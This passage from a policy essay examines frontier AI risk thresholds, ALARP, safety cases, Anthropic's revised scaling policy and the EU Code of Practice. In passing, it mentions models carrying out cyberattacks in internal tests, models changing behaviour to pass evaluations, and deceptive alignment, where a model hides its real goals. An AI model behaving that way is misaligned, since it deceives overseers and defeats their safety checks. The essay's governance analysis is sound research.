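None of the 12 companies expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, so none had a complete risk threshold in GovAI's sense. No company explained in advance why its capability thresholds and safeguards would keep residual risk within a stated tolerance. On the indirect route, that explanation would connect a risk threshold to a capability threshold.

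Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, not practice, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. They chose a deliberately demanding standard. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

That replacement removed what many people had understood as a promise to pause. Anthropic had presented the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, although a footnote let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly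 safeguards or a pause. The temptation to reach a convenient result therefore affects capability thresholds as well as risk estimates.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's commentary on the change, Williams and Freund say they were critical at first because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess overall risk and explain its decisions to proceed. They think that keeping the commitment and relying on the footnote would have encouraged Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They still note that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

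Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in some circumstances. For example, it would delay a model that could automate AI research if the company had a clear lead over its competitors but no strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk.

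Unlike ALARP, this test weighs the remaining risk as a whole rather than each further safeguard, so a very useful model could pass even if the company had left out a cheap safeguard.

The reports also describe risk mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend, as "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had raised another rating from "very low" to "low", partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the company also downgraded a verdict from February, after disclosing that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. These revisions suggest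 that the reports can record bad news. But "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so readers cannot tell whether the risk is above or below a numerical threshold.

A model can also cross a capability threshold while the risk it poses is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research organisation METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

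### Attempts to estimate AI risk in numbers

Some researchers are working on the risk estimates. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that existing cyber thresholds rely too much on tests of ability and are weakly linked to evidence of harm. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain factor and each arrow shows one factor affecting the probability of another. An assessor can combine test results, incident reports and expert judgment in one network and update it as new evidence arrives.

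They illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or other access. To use invented numbers, if AI wrote 30% of phishing messages, and recipients fell for 12% of those and 4% of the rest, the overall success rate would be 6.4% (0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4%). If AI's share rose to 80%, the rate would be 10.4%. A full network would include many more factors, such as how well attackers choose their targets and how well defences work, and would account for the uncertainty in each number.

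Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold, and a network cannot determine how much phishing is acceptable. It does show the assumptions behind an estimate, so a critic can dispute one probability without rejecting the whole estimate.

Incident data on cyber risk is also becoming less scarce. The Berkeley researchers describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Phishing attacks are frequent enough for assessors to check a model against them. Assessors could draw a similar network for a biological attack that kills millions, but most of its probabilities would have to come from expert judgment.

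## How a developer would show that it has met the standard

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can check that a developer is within it. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and several other industries write safety cases to make this check possible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting.

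A safety case covers one system, while a company's safety framework covers everything the company develops. The safety case also has to justify the framework. If the framework sets a capability threshold, the developer must explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release. None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 had given such an explanation in advance.

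The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and someone with authority, such as the board or a regulator, uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to take the risk, as in *Edwards*.

### A sketch of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components and sketch each one for an imaginary model.

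| Component | What it covers | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, and the conditions under which the argument holds | A trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI monitor that reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | A yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
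| Arguments | Claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Facts that support the claims | Expert advice, test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of later improvements |

The developer first identifies how the model could cause a catastrophe. It then consults experts on which abilities the model would need, and sets a red line for each. Finally, it tests the model to show that it is below every line. Because users may find ways to get better performance from a model after its release, the developer adds a buffer to cover a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

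This is an inability argument, the kind that Buhl and colleagues expect most early safety cases to use. They present the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case like it would be sound or sufficient even for near-term systems. The figure of 1 in 10 million is also an illustration, and they do not propose it as a limit for AI.

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, that figure is 1,000 times stricter than the upper British line for transporting dangerous substances and 100 times looser than the upper Swiss one. It also equals the lower British line, as calculated with the formula in the Sandia report. A risk that is barely unacceptable under the sketch would therefore be almost low enough to require nothing more under the British rules.

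No developer could show from experience that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million. After n years without a catastrophe, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n, so reaching 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years. The developer has to rely on an argument that the risk is low enough, and even a small chance that the argument is wrong can put the risk above the limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and that a model with this ability would have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of 1 in a million, ten times the limit.

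Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state how confident they are in each claim. The researchers expect early safety cases to have broad, qualitative objectives, or to use capability thresholds as a substitute for risk. They expect safety cases to move towards direct measurements of risk as methods improve.

Inability arguments will also stop working as models become more capable. A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic could not with Claude Opus 4, needs a different argument. It might argue that its safeguards would prevent harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that the model is safe (deference). In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. Behavioural tests may also become less informative, because a model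 could change its behaviour to pass them. Buhl and colleagues think developers may increasingly need evidence from a model's internal workings or its training.

### What an ALARP objective would add

Buhl and colleagues mention ALARP in one sentence of their discussion of objectives. Citing the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, they note that other industries commonly place an ALARP region between unacceptable and acceptable risk. They explain ALARP as a duty to implement "all reasonable mitigations" and do not mention gross disproportion. They do not recommend an ALARP objective for AI or describe an argument that would satisfy one.

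In the sketch, the argument is complete once the developer has shown that the model is below the red lines. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from British practice. Under an ALARP objective, the developer would also have to list the further measures it had considered and rejected. For the model in the sketch, these might include identity checks for free accounts, removing some biology papers from the training data, more human review of conversations, and a later release. The developer would estimate the cost of each measure and how much risk it would remove, then explain why the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

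Besides checking the reasons on the list, the reviewer would need to know what other developers do and what recent research has made possible, because a developer could leave out a measure it did not want to adopt.

How much an ALARP objective would require depends on where the regulator sets the upper line. Suppose the line is the sketch's 1 in 10 million, with the earlier assumptions of £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10. A developer just below the line would have to spend up to £2,000 a year to remove the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the line were 1 in 10,000, as in the British transport rules, the maximum would be £2 million a year. With a very strict upper line, ALARP would therefore require little further spending unless an accident could be much larger. At 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to spend up to £20 million a year to remove the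 risk of an accident that kills 10 million people.

### Safety cases or specific rules

A regulator could instead write specific rules, for example by naming the tests that every developer must run. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit the frontier AI industry better. The systems change quickly and nobody fully understands how they work, so a regulator would struggle to specify adequate precautions. Rules could soon become outdated, and companies that complied with them would have little incentive to develop better precautions. With a safety case, the developer has to find adequate safeguards, and it usually has more information and expertise than the regulator. Few companies develop frontier AI, and most can afford to produce safety cases.

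The researchers concede that reviewers have to use their judgment, so they may treat similar companies differently and will sometimes accept an inadequate safety case. They also concede that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. A regulator could publish its guidance and explain individual decisions, but rules would still be easier to scrutinise.

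Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, could be a problem under either approach. Companies may find it easier to lobby over rules than over the review of a safety case. But subjective reviews leave more room for favours, and a regulator that never has to work out what good practice looks like may come to depend on companies for expertise.

There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics argue that they give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues conclude from other industries that safety cases need a capable reviewer, since errors and confirmation bias can otherwise affect them badly. Their sources include the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

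Their advice therefore depends on who is using the safety case. Developers should start writing safety cases now, partly because practice will improve the methods, and should promise not to release future generations of models until their own reviewers have approved a safety case. Decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and should be wary of relying on them too heavily until reviewers have enough capacity. Regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers what they expect.

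The authors still say that a developer should not deploy an advanced system if nobody knows how to make a convincing argument that it is safe. This is firmer than the position in the thresholds paper, which would let a company exceed a risk threshold and still go ahead. The two positions are compatible only if a company can make a convincing safety case despite its own unfavourable risk estimate, for instance by showing that the estimate is unreliable.

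### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between rules and broader duties as a spectrum. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle that drivers must interpret. For frontier AI, the paper recommends that policymakers start mostly with principles, supervise companies closely and add more specific rules as good practice emerges.

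The GovAI researchers vary this approach by type of requirement. Reporting requirements can be specific because governments already know roughly what information they want about a model. Requirements for testing dangerous capabilities should stay abstract for now, because the science is immature and a company's own staff usually know best how to draw out what its model can do.

The US nuclear regulator moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, which many considered burdensome and which failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. In the 1990s it began to shift towards principles. The researchers see an important difference from AI, because the US military developed nuclear technology first and regulators therefore initially knew more than industry did, which is not true of AI.

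Schuett and colleagues do not discuss ALARP or reasonable practicability. One of their sample principles is that "risks from frontier AI systems are reduced to an acceptable level". Under that principle, a developer could stop reducing risk once it reached the acceptable level, while an ALARP duty would require it to consider what else it could do. An ALARP duty would also be a principle in their sense, because it leaves the developer to work out which measures to take. Their case for principles could therefore support an ALARP duty, but it would support a duty to reach an acceptable level equally well.

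The GovAI researchers suggest that a regulator might require a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier system. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, because developers' interests differ from the public's and someone has to check how companies interpret their duties.

### A challenge from safety engineering

Specialists in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, have objected to how AI researchers use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most work on frontier AI treats a safety case as a justification that a developer produces when it wants to release a model. The developer tests the finished system, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design,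 and test flights are only part of the evidence.

The three University of York researchers want developers to begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. In their example, the main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide the supporting argument by hazard, using deceptive alignment (when a model hides its real goals) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer must give evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

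GovAI researchers had already recommended much of this. Buhl and colleagues call a safety case a living document. They advise developers to outline the argument when planning a training run and use it to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. After release, developers should check whether the safeguards work as well as the safety case assumed, and update it when, for example, users discover a new way around them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 paper discusses these steps, but only briefly. Their criticism applies better to the paper's sketch of a safety case, where the evidence comes almost entirely from consulting experts and testing the finished model, and no claim depends on a design decision.

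The York researchers also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because they think this removes the flexibility safety cases are meant to provide. They are criticising other authors, but the GovAI paper contains a similar idea. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to identify good practice at the frontier, then write it into rules for later systems of similar capability. Rules that allowed justified exceptions, as HSE's good practice does, would largely meet the objection.

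Unlike the GovAI researchers, Feakins and colleagues present ALARP as a solution to a specific problem. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its risk seems infinite because the severity seems infinite. They argue that ALARP eases this problem because it lets the person responsible for the risk deploy the system once the effort needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction.

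The argument works only if the catastrophe has a finite value. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every measure that reduced the risk at all, including never releasing the model. Someone must therefore decide how bad the catastrophe would be before a developer can use ALARP to determine when to stop adding safety measures.

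Their example of managing residual risk has a related gap. In it, a developer finds weapons-relevant information in the training data and cannot remove all of it. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, finds this imperfect, and then also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The record shows which measures the developer took and in what order. To meet the gross disproportion test, the developer would also have to show why it did not do more, such as filtering out part of the data.

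### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do this. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, though this is not conclusive evidence.

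Three chairs and six vice-chairs led the drafting of the chapter on safety and security. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, a co-author of both 2024 GovAI papers on thresholds and safety cases. In a joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs say that the Commission appointed them as independent experts. The chapter therefore does not represent GovAI's views, even where it resembles the papers.

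Under the Code, a company identifies systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must set its acceptance criteria in advance and justify them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk is acceptable but cannot adjust that level when they want to release a model. This follows the thresholds paper's advice to commit early, but it leaves companies with a choice that, according to the paper, regulators should ideally make.

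A code could require a company both to keep risk below an unacceptable level and to reduce it further beneath that level. The final text, which the drafters completed in July 2025, mostly combines these requirements into one test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies commit to appropriate safety mitigations throughout a model's life "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must keep monitoring a model after release and act if its risk changes. But the Code has no middle band in which a company must adopt each further safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Earlier drafts are weak evidence of what companies agreed to, since the drafters warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that significant changes were likely.

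Two principles in the final Code come closer to ALARP. One is that companies should assess and mitigate each risk in proportion to its size. HSE also demands more where the risk is greater, but this principle does not require companies to compare a safeguard's cost with its benefit. The other is that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This may make the Code stricter than ALARP, since HSE does not require a firm to match the best that anyone does.

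No frontier AI law in force by December 2026 appears to impose an ALARP duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not specify how far they must reduce risk. The closest duty may be the general one in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which already applies to AI developers that employ people in Britain. It is much less clear whether that duty covers harm that a released model might do to the public.
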